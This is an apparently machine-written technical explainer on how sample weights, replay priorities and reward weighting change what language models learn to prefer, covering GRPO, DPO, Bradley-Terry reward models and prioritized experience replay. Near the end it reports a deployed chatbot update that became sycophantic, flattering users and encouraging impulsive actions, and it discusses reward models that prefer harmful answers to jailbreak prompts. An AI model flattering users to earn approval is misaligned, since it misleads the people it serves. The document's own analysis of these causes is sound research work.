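# How replay priorities and sample weights change what language models learn to prefer

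## What does training on preferences involve, and where do weights enter?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, after the model has learned to predict text. Developers adjust the model toward answers that a judge has rated well. The judge may be a person, a second model trained to predict people's ratings, or a program that checks whether an answer is right. Developers rarely give all of this data equal influence. They skip some prompts, train several times on some answers, and average errors in ways that make some words count more than others. They usually do this to save computing time or keep training stable, but it also changes the mix of judgements the model learns from.

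In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, using a checker that gave +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. They stored recent answers and trained on some of them again, choosing more often those whose reward stood out from the rewards of other answers to the same problem, because such answers provide most of the learning signal. Accuracy rose, and correct answers were longer relative to wrong ones than in training without the store, although the reward did not depend on length. The researchers conjecture that their rule favoured rare correct answers to hard problems, which tend to be long.

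### The training loop

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy because it is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. In each round of training, the training program picks a batch of prompts, the policy generates one or more complete answers to each, called rollouts, and a judge scores the rollouts. The program then updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The next round uses the updated policy.

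*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), used about 144,000 mathematics questions. It generated 64 rollouts for each question it sampled, made a single update and then generated new rollouts. The policy therefore shapes its own later training data, because rollouts that an update makes more likely will appear more often in the next batch.

When the judgements come from people, two stages usually precede the loop. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard pipeline, in which developers first fine-tune the model on answers written by people, then train a reward model on human comparisons to score any answer. The reward model scores the rollouts inside the loop because asking a person about every one would be far too slow.

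### From judgements to losses

The raw material for a reward model is the preference pair: a prompt $x$, the answer that the annotator preferred, $y_w$, and the one the annotator rejected, $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model turns scores into probabilities of winning such a comparison:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$. Equal scores mean a 50% chance each, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Only the gap counts, so adding 100 to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\phi$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising

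$$L_{\text{RM}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, here over the pairs in the dataset. By default, each pair counts once.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual aim of human-feedback training, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy for that aim is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and that term cancels when one takes the gap between two answers. What remains is the score that the policy itself implies for an answer,

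$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$. Putting this score into the Bradley-Terry loss, in place of the reward model's, gives

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

DPO in this form trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, without new rollouts. Its gradient already weights the pairs unequally, with more weight on pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order.

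Methods that do generate rollouts mostly rest on the policy gradient. The aim is a high average reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[A(x,y)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right],\qquad A=R-b.$$

The index $t$ runs over the answer's tokens, which are word fragments, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before token $t$. Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ makes that token more likely. The advantage $A$ sets how far to move, and a negative $A$ reverses the direction. The baseline $b$ is a reference level of reward. If it does not depend on the sampled answer, subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to one, but a good choice of baseline makes the estimate much less noisy.

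GRPO takes its baseline from the rollouts themselves. For each prompt it generates a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ and sets

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Take eight rollouts with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one is correct, it gets about +2.65 and the seven failures about −0.38 each. If all eight are right, or all wrong, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and implementations set the advantage to zero or drop the group. A lone success therefore has more than two and a half times the advantage of one among four, before any engineer has touched the weights.

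The program then maximises, averaged over prompts,

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big),$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio further once it has left a narrow band around 1 in the direction the advantage favours. The version in *DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

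### What kind of judgement is it?

These formulas accept a number from any source, but the sources differ. A human preference is a direct judgement between two answers, made by a person who may be careless or have unusual taste. A reward-model score is an estimate from a model fitted to many such judgements. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final number matches the known answer or whether the code passes its tests.

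*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats learning from human feedback and learning from verifiable rewards as different statistical problems. Learning from human feedback is hard because it requires inferring a hidden standard of quality from noisy comparisons that contradict one another. Verifiable rewards come from a checker and have little noise, but successes can be rare and therefore hard to find. A checker also covers only a narrow part of what makes an answer good.

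The difference matters for weighting because many schemes put extra weight on surprising items. Suppose annotators mislabel one pair in ten, a reward model ranks 95 pairs in 100 correctly, and the two kinds of error are independent. In 1,000 pairs, the model and the label will disagree on 140. The label will be wrong in 95 of those and the model in 45, so extra training on disagreements would mostly reinforce the annotators' mistakes. If a faultless checker supplied the labels, the same rule would select only the model's errors. A weighting scheme that helps on mathematics may therefore harm learning from human preferences, and Yoo and colleagues accordingly don't claim that their results transfer to learned reward models or human feedback.

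The scale of the rewards can also act as a weight. In runs that mixed checkable prompts with open-ended chat, *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports dividing the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them near the checker's scale. Under a plain policy gradient, rewards twenty times larger produce gradients twenty times larger. GRPO removes such differences between prompts by dividing by the standard deviation.

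### Old data and importance weights

Data are on-policy if the current policy generated them, and off-policy if an older or different one did. A replay buffer stores past rollouts, from which the program draws training batches. Most language-model training still doesn't use one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found current practice "overwhelmingly on-policy", with developers discarding rollouts after a few gradient steps.

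Staleness is the number of policy updates between generating a rollout and training on it. It is easily confused with freshness and drift. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) calls a batch fresh if no update has yet used its rollouts, but such a batch can still be stale, because a slow rollout may arrive several updates after the policy began generating it. The paper also separates the age of the generating policy from its drift, which is how far the current token probabilities have moved from the old ones. For example, ten tiny updates may produce less drift than one large update.

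Drift can appear even at age zero, because developers usually generate text with one piece of software and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that nominally on-policy data can therefore be slightly off-policy. The gap can be serious. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) generated rollouts in a coarser number format than they trained in. By iteration 30, GRPO had fallen below the untrained model on all five of their mathematics benchmarks, even though no rollouts were stale.

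The standard remedy is the importance weight. Let $\mu$ be the policy that generated the data and $\pi$ the one whose average is wanted. For any quantity $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)]=\sum_y \pi(y)f(y)=\sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y)$$
$$=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[w(y)f(y)],\qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

An answer that the current policy $\pi$ would write twice as often as the old policy $\mu$ gets a weight of 2. The identity holds only if $\mu$ could have produced every answer that contributes to the average under $\pi$, because weighting can't account for answers that could never appear in the data.

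For a whole answer, $w$ is the product of all its tokens' ratios, which makes it volatile. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the new policy, the answer's weight is about 21,000. GRPO instead weights each token by its own ratio. This makes the weights less volatile, but it no longer gives the exact on-policy gradient.

Effective sample size measures how much a set of uneven weights costs. For a batch of $B$ items with weights $w_1,\dots,w_B$,

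$$\text{ESS}=\frac{(w_1+w_2+\dots+w_B)^2}{w_1^2+w_2^2+\dots+w_B^2}.$$

Four equal weights give an ESS of 4. Weights of 5, 1, 1 and 1 give 64/28, or about 2.3, so that batch is about as informative as 2.3 equally weighted samples. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance of the weighted gradient is roughly that of a single sample divided by the ESS, provided weights and gradients are only weakly correlated. The ESS measures how even the weights are, not whether they are right, so a batch of very old rollouts, all given weight 1, has a perfect ESS.

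### Five places where weight enters

Weight can enter at the prompt, the rollout, the preference pair, the token, or through the age of the data.

The program weights prompts by sampling some more often or discarding some. Most commonly, it drops groups whose rewards are all equal. In the runs by Yoo and colleagues, only 34% of generated groups had mixed rewards for the smallest model and 49% for the largest, so more than half of the groups contributed nothing to training. The program can also favour individual rollouts within a group. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a method that deliberately influences answer length by sampling a large group, keeping the answers that rank best on brevity or on reward per token, and setting the advantage of the rest to zero.

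Developers weight preference pairs by filtering or repeating them. Filtering can change which traits are preferred. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) found that it changed the share of pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred. Loss aggregation, the rule that combines per-token losses into one number, determines how much weight each token gets. In GRPO, the factor $1/|y_i|$ gives each token in a 100-token answer ten times the influence of a token in a 1,000-token answer with the same advantage.

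A rollout's age acts as a weight in any system with a buffer. Yoo and colleagues delete rollouts more than ten training steps old, while *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gradually lowers a rollout's priority (the number that sets its chance of being drawn) as it ages.

### Effective weight

Some of these mechanisms change how often the program draws an item, and others change how much the item's loss counts after the draw. An item's effective weight accounts for both effects by multiplying its chance of being drawn by its weight in the loss.

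Suppose three items have gradients $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$. If we draw them equally often but double the first item's loss, the average update is $(2g_1+g_2+g_3)/3$. If we instead keep the losses the same and draw the first item twice as often as each of the others, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the average update is $(2g_1+g_2+g_3)/4$. These updates point in the same direction and differ only by a constant factor, which we can offset by adjusting the learning rate. Now suppose the gradients, measured along the direction that lengthens answers, are +3, −2 and −2. Without either change, the average is −1/3 and answers get shorter. Either change makes the average positive, so answers get longer.

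Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020) proved in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* that for any scheme that draws items by priority, there is a loss on evenly drawn items with the same expected gradient. That loss is the original loss multiplied by each item's priority over the average priority, with the priorities held constant when taking the gradient. In some of their tests on video games and simulated robots, they could replace prioritized drawing with such a loss without reducing performance. The gradients match only on average, so individual batches still differ. Drawing large-gradient items more often and taking equal-sized steps gives less noisy updates than drawing items evenly and mixing large steps with small ones.

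Training from a prioritized buffer therefore differs from on-policy training in two ways. The rollouts come from older policies, which can be corrected with the ratio $\pi/\mu$, and the buffer draws them unevenly, which can be corrected by dividing each loss by the item's probability of being drawn. Yoo and colleagues use the policy ratio only in clipped form. They deliberately omit the second correction because, at full strength, it would give the same expected update as drawing evenly from the buffer and so cancel the priorities.

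## When does weighting examples differently change what a model learns to prefer?

Giving an example more effective weight pushes training to fit it sooner and more closely. Whether this changes the preference the model ends up with depends on whether the examples compete. If one model can fit every example as well as possible, the same solution is best under any positive weights. But if fitting one example better means fitting another worse, the best solution depends on their relative weights.

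The first claim has a short proof. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on example $i$ and $w_i>0$ its weight, and suppose some parameters $\theta^*$ minimise every $\ell_i$ at once. Then for any other parameters $\theta$,

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)\ \ge\ \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta^*),$$

because the inequality holds for each term separately. The weights can change how training gets to $\theta^*$, but $\theta^*$ stays optimal. The argument needs positive weights. An example with weight zero no longer constrains the model at all, so discarding data can have effects that merely down-weighting it does not.

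Mathematics with a reliable checker is close to this case. Solving one problem correctly doesn't make the answer to another wrong, so a capable enough policy could get a perfect score. Many different policies could do so, because the score doesn't depend on whether correct answers are brief or rambling. The weights used along the way can influence which of these policies training approaches. Training also usually stops well short of a perfect score. Human preferences are further from this case because people often want different things from the same prompt.

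### A worked conflict

Suppose annotators compare a concise and a detailed answer to one prompt, and 60% of the labels favour the concise one. Let $d$ be the concise answer's score minus the detailed answer's score. The Bradley-Terry loss is

$$L(d)=-0.6\log\sigma(d)-0.4\log\sigma(-d),$$

and its derivative is $\sigma(d)-0.6$. The minimum is therefore where $\sigma(d)=0.6$, which gives $d=\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. No single gap suits both groups, so the reward model reproduces the vote share.

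Doubling the weight of the labels that favour detail brings their total to 0.8, against 0.6 for the other labels. The reward model then gives the detailed answer a $0.8/1.4\approx57\%$ chance of winning, a log-odds of $\log(0.8/0.6)\approx0.29$ in its favour. Any weight above 1.5 on those labels would have reversed the preference.

This small change in scores can have a large effect on the policy. With a drift penalty of strength $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model equally likely to write either answer, the policy chooses the concise answer 98% of the time under the unweighted scores, but the detailed answer 95% of the time under the reweighted scores.

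The reversal disappears if the prompt reveals who is asking. Say the labels for concise answers come from experts, those for detailed answers come from beginners, and the prompt shows which is which. The reward model can then learn a separate gap for each group, $d_E$ and $d_B$:

$$L=-0.6\log\sigma(d_E)-0.4\,w\log\sigma(-d_B).$$

Each term can shrink without enlarging the other, so training pushes $d_E$ up and $d_B$ down for any positive weight $w$. The policy can answer experts concisely and beginners in detail.

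The same holds when members of a group disagree. If 90% of beginners prefer detail, doubling the weight of every beginner's label doubles the totals for and against detail, so the best-fitting gap stays the same. Doubling only the labels that the model had predicted were unlikely would change the gap. In general, weights that depend on the label change the model's best prediction, while weights that depend only on the model's input don't, provided the model can fit each distinct input separately.

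### Do the weights wear off?

In the expert-and-beginner example, the loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, so there is no finite best gap and the weights affect only how fast the gaps grow. This suggests that the weights' influence should fade in long training. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found this effect in a network trained to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 photographs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256, for 1,000 passes over the data. Early in training, the share of test images labelled as dogs followed the weights, but by the end there was no clear relation.

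They also checked whether networks trained with different weights agreed on individual images. For each of 17 weightings, they took a majority vote over nine random starts. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on an image's label. Random starts with the same weighting agreed 78% of the time. Voting removes some of the randomness, so the two figures aren't quite comparable, but they suggest that extreme weights affected the labels no more than the random start did.

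The effect was also small after the researchers flipped 5% of the training labels. The network was large enough to memorise the wrong labels along with the right ones. The 60/40 example assumed many labels on the same pair, but most preference datasets label a given pair only once or a few times. A large reward model trained for long enough could therefore memorise labels from both camps without having to trade them off against each other on its training data.

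But preference training rarely runs that long. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. A penalty on large parameters also preserved some of the example weights' influence, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Removing examples from one class had a lasting effect, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo it. All of these experiments used fixed datasets. When a policy generates its own rollouts, a temporary effect of the example weights can change the data it later trains on.

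Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a theory for both cases in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, gradient descent on a linear model turns toward the boundary with the widest margin, whatever the weights. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks only as $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound. If no straight boundary can separate the classes, the weights help determine where training ends.

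The shape of the loss explains why the weights fade. Let $z$ be the margin by which the model gets an example right. For large $z$ the logistic loss is roughly $e^{-z}$, and

$$w\,e^{-z}=e^{-(z-\log w)}.$$

Under the standard loss, a weight of 256 acts like a shift of about 5.5 in the margin, which becomes negligible as margins grow. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, proposed losses that fall more slowly with the margin $z$, like $1/z^\alpha$. With these losses, a weight $w$ acts like dividing the margin by $w^{1/\alpha}$, a proportional change that doesn't fade as margins grow. In their image experiments, a loss of this kind beat the reweighted standard loss by up to 9% in test accuracy. The Bradley-Terry loss has the same exponential tail as the standard loss, so the effect of weights should also fade for a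 reward model that fits every pair and keeps training.

Updating the example weights during training doesn't avoid the problem. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) analysed methods that do this. Very large models still ended up close to the result of unweighted training, even with a small penalty on the parameters.

Weights can work in smaller models, but they may need to be stronger than the usual rule suggests. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) found this when only a network's last layer is retrained, on data that this layer often can't separate. If a fifth of the examples belong to the rare class, the usual rule gives them a weight of 4. With one parameter for every five examples, the paper's formula for equal error rates in a simplified setting gives 7. No weight equalises the error rates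 when there are more than two parameters for every five examples.

The most recent of these studies, *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026), examines the early phase of training, which is the relevant phase for short fine-tuning runs. The study trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and 10 of each of two others. With ordinary training, the network learned to distinguish the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weighting by inverse frequency, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In the study's simplified mathematical model, both methods reach the same end point, so weighting changes the model a developer gets by stopping at step 100 but not the one they would get by training indefinitely.

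### Hidden context and the Borda count

In the 60/40 example, the trouble came from a fact that influenced the labels but wasn't available to the model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such facts hidden context. Examples include an annotator's identity and the criterion an annotator applied.

They proved what a reward model learns when hidden context is present, assuming that annotators compare all pairs equally often and that the model can assign any score to any answer. Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of annotators who prefer answer $a$ to answer $c$. Setting the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss to zero gives, for each answer $a$,

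$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c).$$

With two answers, this is the equation from the 60/40 example. With more than two, the model matches each answer's total number of wins but may be wrong about individual pairs. Its scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average chance of beating another candidate.

The Borda count measures how often people prefer an answer and largely ignores how strongly they prefer it. The researchers imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information, while the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 10. Showing it has an average benefit of $0.2\times10-0.8\times1=1.2$, but users vote 80 to 20 against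 it. Weighting the low-income students' labels more than 4 times as heavily as the others would reverse the result.

To choose that weight, however, a developer must know which users are poor and how much they stand to gain, and comparisons alone don't provide this information. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can always use comparisons with hidden context to rank answers by average benefit, even with unlimited data. The ranking is correct under more favorable conditions, such as when the hidden differences act like the same random noise on every answer.

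They also tested the idea on human preference data. In the HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the reward model's input doesn't show which criterion they used. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into complying with harmful requests.

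| Labels used for training | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The first three rows are in effect three weightings of one dataset, and the resulting models learn very different preferences. The last row uses the researchers' own method, which predicts a range of possible scores for each answer and ranks answers by a score near the bottom of that range. Answers on which the two criteria conflict have a wide range, so they rank lower. This method reduced the harmful preferences without anyone recording which criterion produced which label, but it lowered agreement on helpfulness by two percentage points.

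### Which answers get compared

Developers seldom compare all pairs equally often. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, let each answer $y$ enter a comparison with its own probability $\mu(y)$. The Borda count then becomes

$$\text{BC}(x)=\sum_y\mu(y)\,p(x,y),$$

where an answer drawn against itself counts as half a win. Beating a frequent opponent therefore counts for more than beating a rare one.

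For example, suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 80% prefer B to C. If all three appear equally often, B scores 0.567 and A scores 0.55, so B ranks first even though most people prefer A to it. If C's share falls to 20% and A and B rise to 40% each, A ranks first, with 0.55 to B's 0.52, although people's preferences and the label weights are unchanged. A single set of scores can't reproduce all three preference rates, so the sampling determines which ones it fits best.

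To measure the harm, Gölz and colleagues define an alignment method's distortion as the best achievable average benefit to users divided by the average benefit the method delivers, in the worst case. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1. They assume that each user's choices follow a personal Bradley-Terry model, with a parameter $k$ for how reliably users choose the answer they like better. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

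$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}.$$

If users choose their favourite over their least favourite answer 99% of the time, $k$ is about 4.6 and this limit is about 2.34.

Reward-model training and DPO can do much worse. When the policy must stay close to a reference model, their distortion can grow exponentially in $k$. The proof uses three answers, A, B and C. Annotators see C far more often than A or B, so the scores of A and B depend almost entirely on comparisons with C. A is far better than B on average, but a tiny minority loves B, so B beats C slightly more often than A does. The reference model almost never writes C, so the new policy must mostly choose between A and B, and it chooses B. If the choice of one answer in a pair can depend on the other, the distortion has no upper limit.

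An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, attains the best possible guarantee regardless of how developers sample the pairs. It looks for a policy that, on average, wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy within the permitted distance of the reference policy. It uses each pair's win rate, and sampling a pair more often makes the estimate of that rate more precise without changing the rate itself.

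These are worst-case theorems about one prompt at a time, with no experiments on language models. Gölz and colleagues also don't know whether the exponential result holds when developers draw the answers for comparison from the reference model itself, as they often do. For that case they have only a weaker lower bound, roughly $k$ when $k$ is large.

### Training on an unrepresentative world

A similar problem arises when an agent learns by acting and the training program chooses which situations it meets. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, studied curricula that favour situations the agent can learn most from. If such a curriculum shows a self-driving car many icy roads, the car may learn to treat every road as icy and drive very slowly even in fine weather. They call this curriculum-induced covariate shift.

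In one of their games, an agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana, without knowing which is correct. The reward is 3 for a correct apple and 10 for a correct banana. The apple is correct in 70% of levels, so always choosing it averages 2.1, while always choosing the banana averages 3. If a curriculum made the apple correct in more than 77% of levels, the apple would become the better choice in training, even though the banana is better at the true share of 70%. An unrestricted curriculum kept changing how often each fruit was correct, and its agent did worst. The best agent came from a curriculum that varied the number of rooms but kept the apple correct in 70% of levels.

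As with the prompt that reveals who is asking, the shift is harmless if the agent can work out the hidden fact from what it has already seen and the curriculum still includes every situation that occurs in reality. If the agent can't work it out, keeping the hidden facts at their true frequencies solves the problem but gives up the extra practice on rare ones. The researchers' method, SAMPLR, solves the problem while keeping the extra practice. The curriculum still chooses the situations, but before each update the program replaces what happened next with an outcome drawn at its true probability, given everything the agent has observed.

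In tests on simulated racetracks with invisible ice, SAMPLR scored 616 at realistic ice rates (about 6% of the track on average), against 543 for the uncorrected curriculum and 618 for holding the frequencies fixed. With ice on 40% of the track, the scores were 195, 43 and 75, in the same order. The method requires the true frequencies and a simulator that can be reset to any state. Chatbot developers have neither for human users, but they could at least keep different kinds of user in realistic proportions for prompts that don't show which kind of user wrote them.

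### Reweighting the reward itself

Changing the weights inside the reward usually changes which answer scores highest, whereas changing sample weights can leave the best policy the same. Suppose the main reward, with a weight of 1, gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while a measure of user approval gives them 0.3 and 0.9. The candid answer has the higher total until the approval measure's weight passes two-thirds, after which the flattering answer does. More model capacity or training time doesn't remove this effect.

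OpenAI had this kind of problem with its 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

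This evidence comes from a deployed product and real human feedback, but it doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Before release, the company's behavioural tests had generally looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users. Such trials partly rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn those ratings would probably do well in them. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it.

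## How does prioritized replay work, and how does it bias learning?

Prioritized replay makes a reinforcement learning agent train again on surprising past experiences more often than on routine ones. Google DeepMind introduced it in 2015 for agents that learn to play video games. How surprising an experience is depends partly on its outcome, such as a lucky reward. Priorities can therefore act like sample weights that depend on the label, which change a model's best prediction.

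### Experience replay and temporal-difference error

A game-playing agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$. Each such step is called a transition. Many agents learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and mostly pick the action with the highest value.

Each transition gives the agent a chance to check its estimate. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is

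$$\delta = r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. The first two terms, the reward just received and the discounted value of the best next action, add up to the target. Suppose the old estimate was 5, the reward is 1, the best next action has a value of 6 and $\gamma=0.9$. The target is 6.4 and the TD error is 1.4, so training raises the estimate. Using estimates to train other estimates in this way is called bootstrapping, and it can spread errors from one state to the next.

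Experience replay stores transitions in a buffer and trains on them repeatedly. The deep Q-network (DQN), which represents the value function with a neural network, keeps the last million transitions. It draws 32 uniformly at random for each update and makes one update for every four new transitions, so it replays each transition about eight times on average. Random sampling breaks up runs of similar consecutive transitions, and reuse lets a rare event contribute to more than one update. Ivanov (2019), in *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, explains that DQN can learn from old data because this kind of learning works with transitions from any policy. The target depends on what followed the action, not on why the action was chosen.

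### From TD errors to priorities

*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) used a toy task to show how wasteful it can be to sample transitions uniformly. In the largest version of the task, an agent must choose the right one of two actions 16 times in a row to earn a reward, and any mistake ends the attempt. The buffer held every possible attempt, a total of 131,070 transitions, only one of which had a reward. The agent learned exponentially faster when an oracle always picked the transition that would most reduce the overall error than when transitions were sampled uniformly.

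Real agents have no such oracle, so Schaul and colleagues used the size of the TD error instead. In this task, ranking transitions by TD error selects the useful ones in roughly the right order. The final, rewarded step has a large error at first. Once its value rises, the estimate for the step before it is too low, so that step has a large error next, and so on back to the start.

Always replaying the transition with the largest error causes problems, however. The program recomputes an item's error only when it replays that item, so a transition with a small initial error might never return. Random rewards produce large errors that no amount of training can remove. Training also concentrates on a small part of the buffer, which encourages overfitting. Schaul and colleagues therefore draw items at random, with probability

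$$P(i)=\frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the priority of item $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly priorities affect sampling. When $\alpha=0$, every item is equally likely to be drawn. In the proportional variant, $p_i=|\delta_i|+\epsilon$, where the small constant $\epsilon$ gives even a perfectly predicted item some chance of being replayed. In the rank-based variant, $p_i$ is 1 divided by the item's rank when items are sorted by error, so it doesn't matter how extreme an outlier is. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* starts from the same formula for $P(i)$.

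A new transition has no TD error yet, so the program gives it the highest priority seen so far. After each replay, the program replaces that transition's priority with the newly computed error. Other transitions keep their old priorities, even though the network has changed since those were computed. Schaul and colleagues noticed that under uniform sampling, some transitions left the buffer without ever being replayed, and the high starting priority fixed this. Recent transitions also tend to have larger errors because training has had less time to reduce them, so prioritization shifts training toward newer data.

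### Correcting for uneven draws

To compensate for the uneven draws, the program multiplies each item's update by

$$w_i=\left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of items in the buffer. With $\beta=0$ there is no correction, and with $\beta=1$ the correction is complete. The program then divides all the weights by the largest one, so that they can only shrink updates.

Take four items with priorities 4, 2, 1 and 1, and let $\alpha=1$:

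| Priority | Draw rate | Loss weight at β = 0.4 | Effective weight at β = 0.4 | Effective weight at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0.57 | 39.5% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.76 | 26% | 25% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 1 | 17% | 25% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 1 | 17% | 25% |

The effective weights here are shares of the total. The draw rate is proportional to $p_i^{\alpha}$ and the loss weight to $p_i^{-\alpha\beta}$, so their product, the effective weight, is proportional to $p_i^{\alpha(1-\beta)}$. Setting $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$ therefore gives the same effective weights as $\alpha=0.6$ with no correction ($\beta=0$).

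Prioritization can still help under full correction. The program visits the first item four times as often as the third, but takes a step a quarter as large each time. Schaul and colleagues argue that many small steps suit neural networks, because a gradient is reliable only near the current parameters. Because the weights are divided by the largest one, raising $\beta$ also acts like lowering the learning rate. In the example, the average weight falls from 1 without correction to 0.5 with full correction.

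For the proportional variant, Schaul and colleagues set $\alpha=0.6$ and raised $\beta$ steadily from 0.4 to 1 by the end of training. They reasoned that a small bias would do little harm early in training, when the policy, the states it visits and the targets are still changing, and that unbiased updates matter most near the end, when the estimates are settling.

### Results on Atari games

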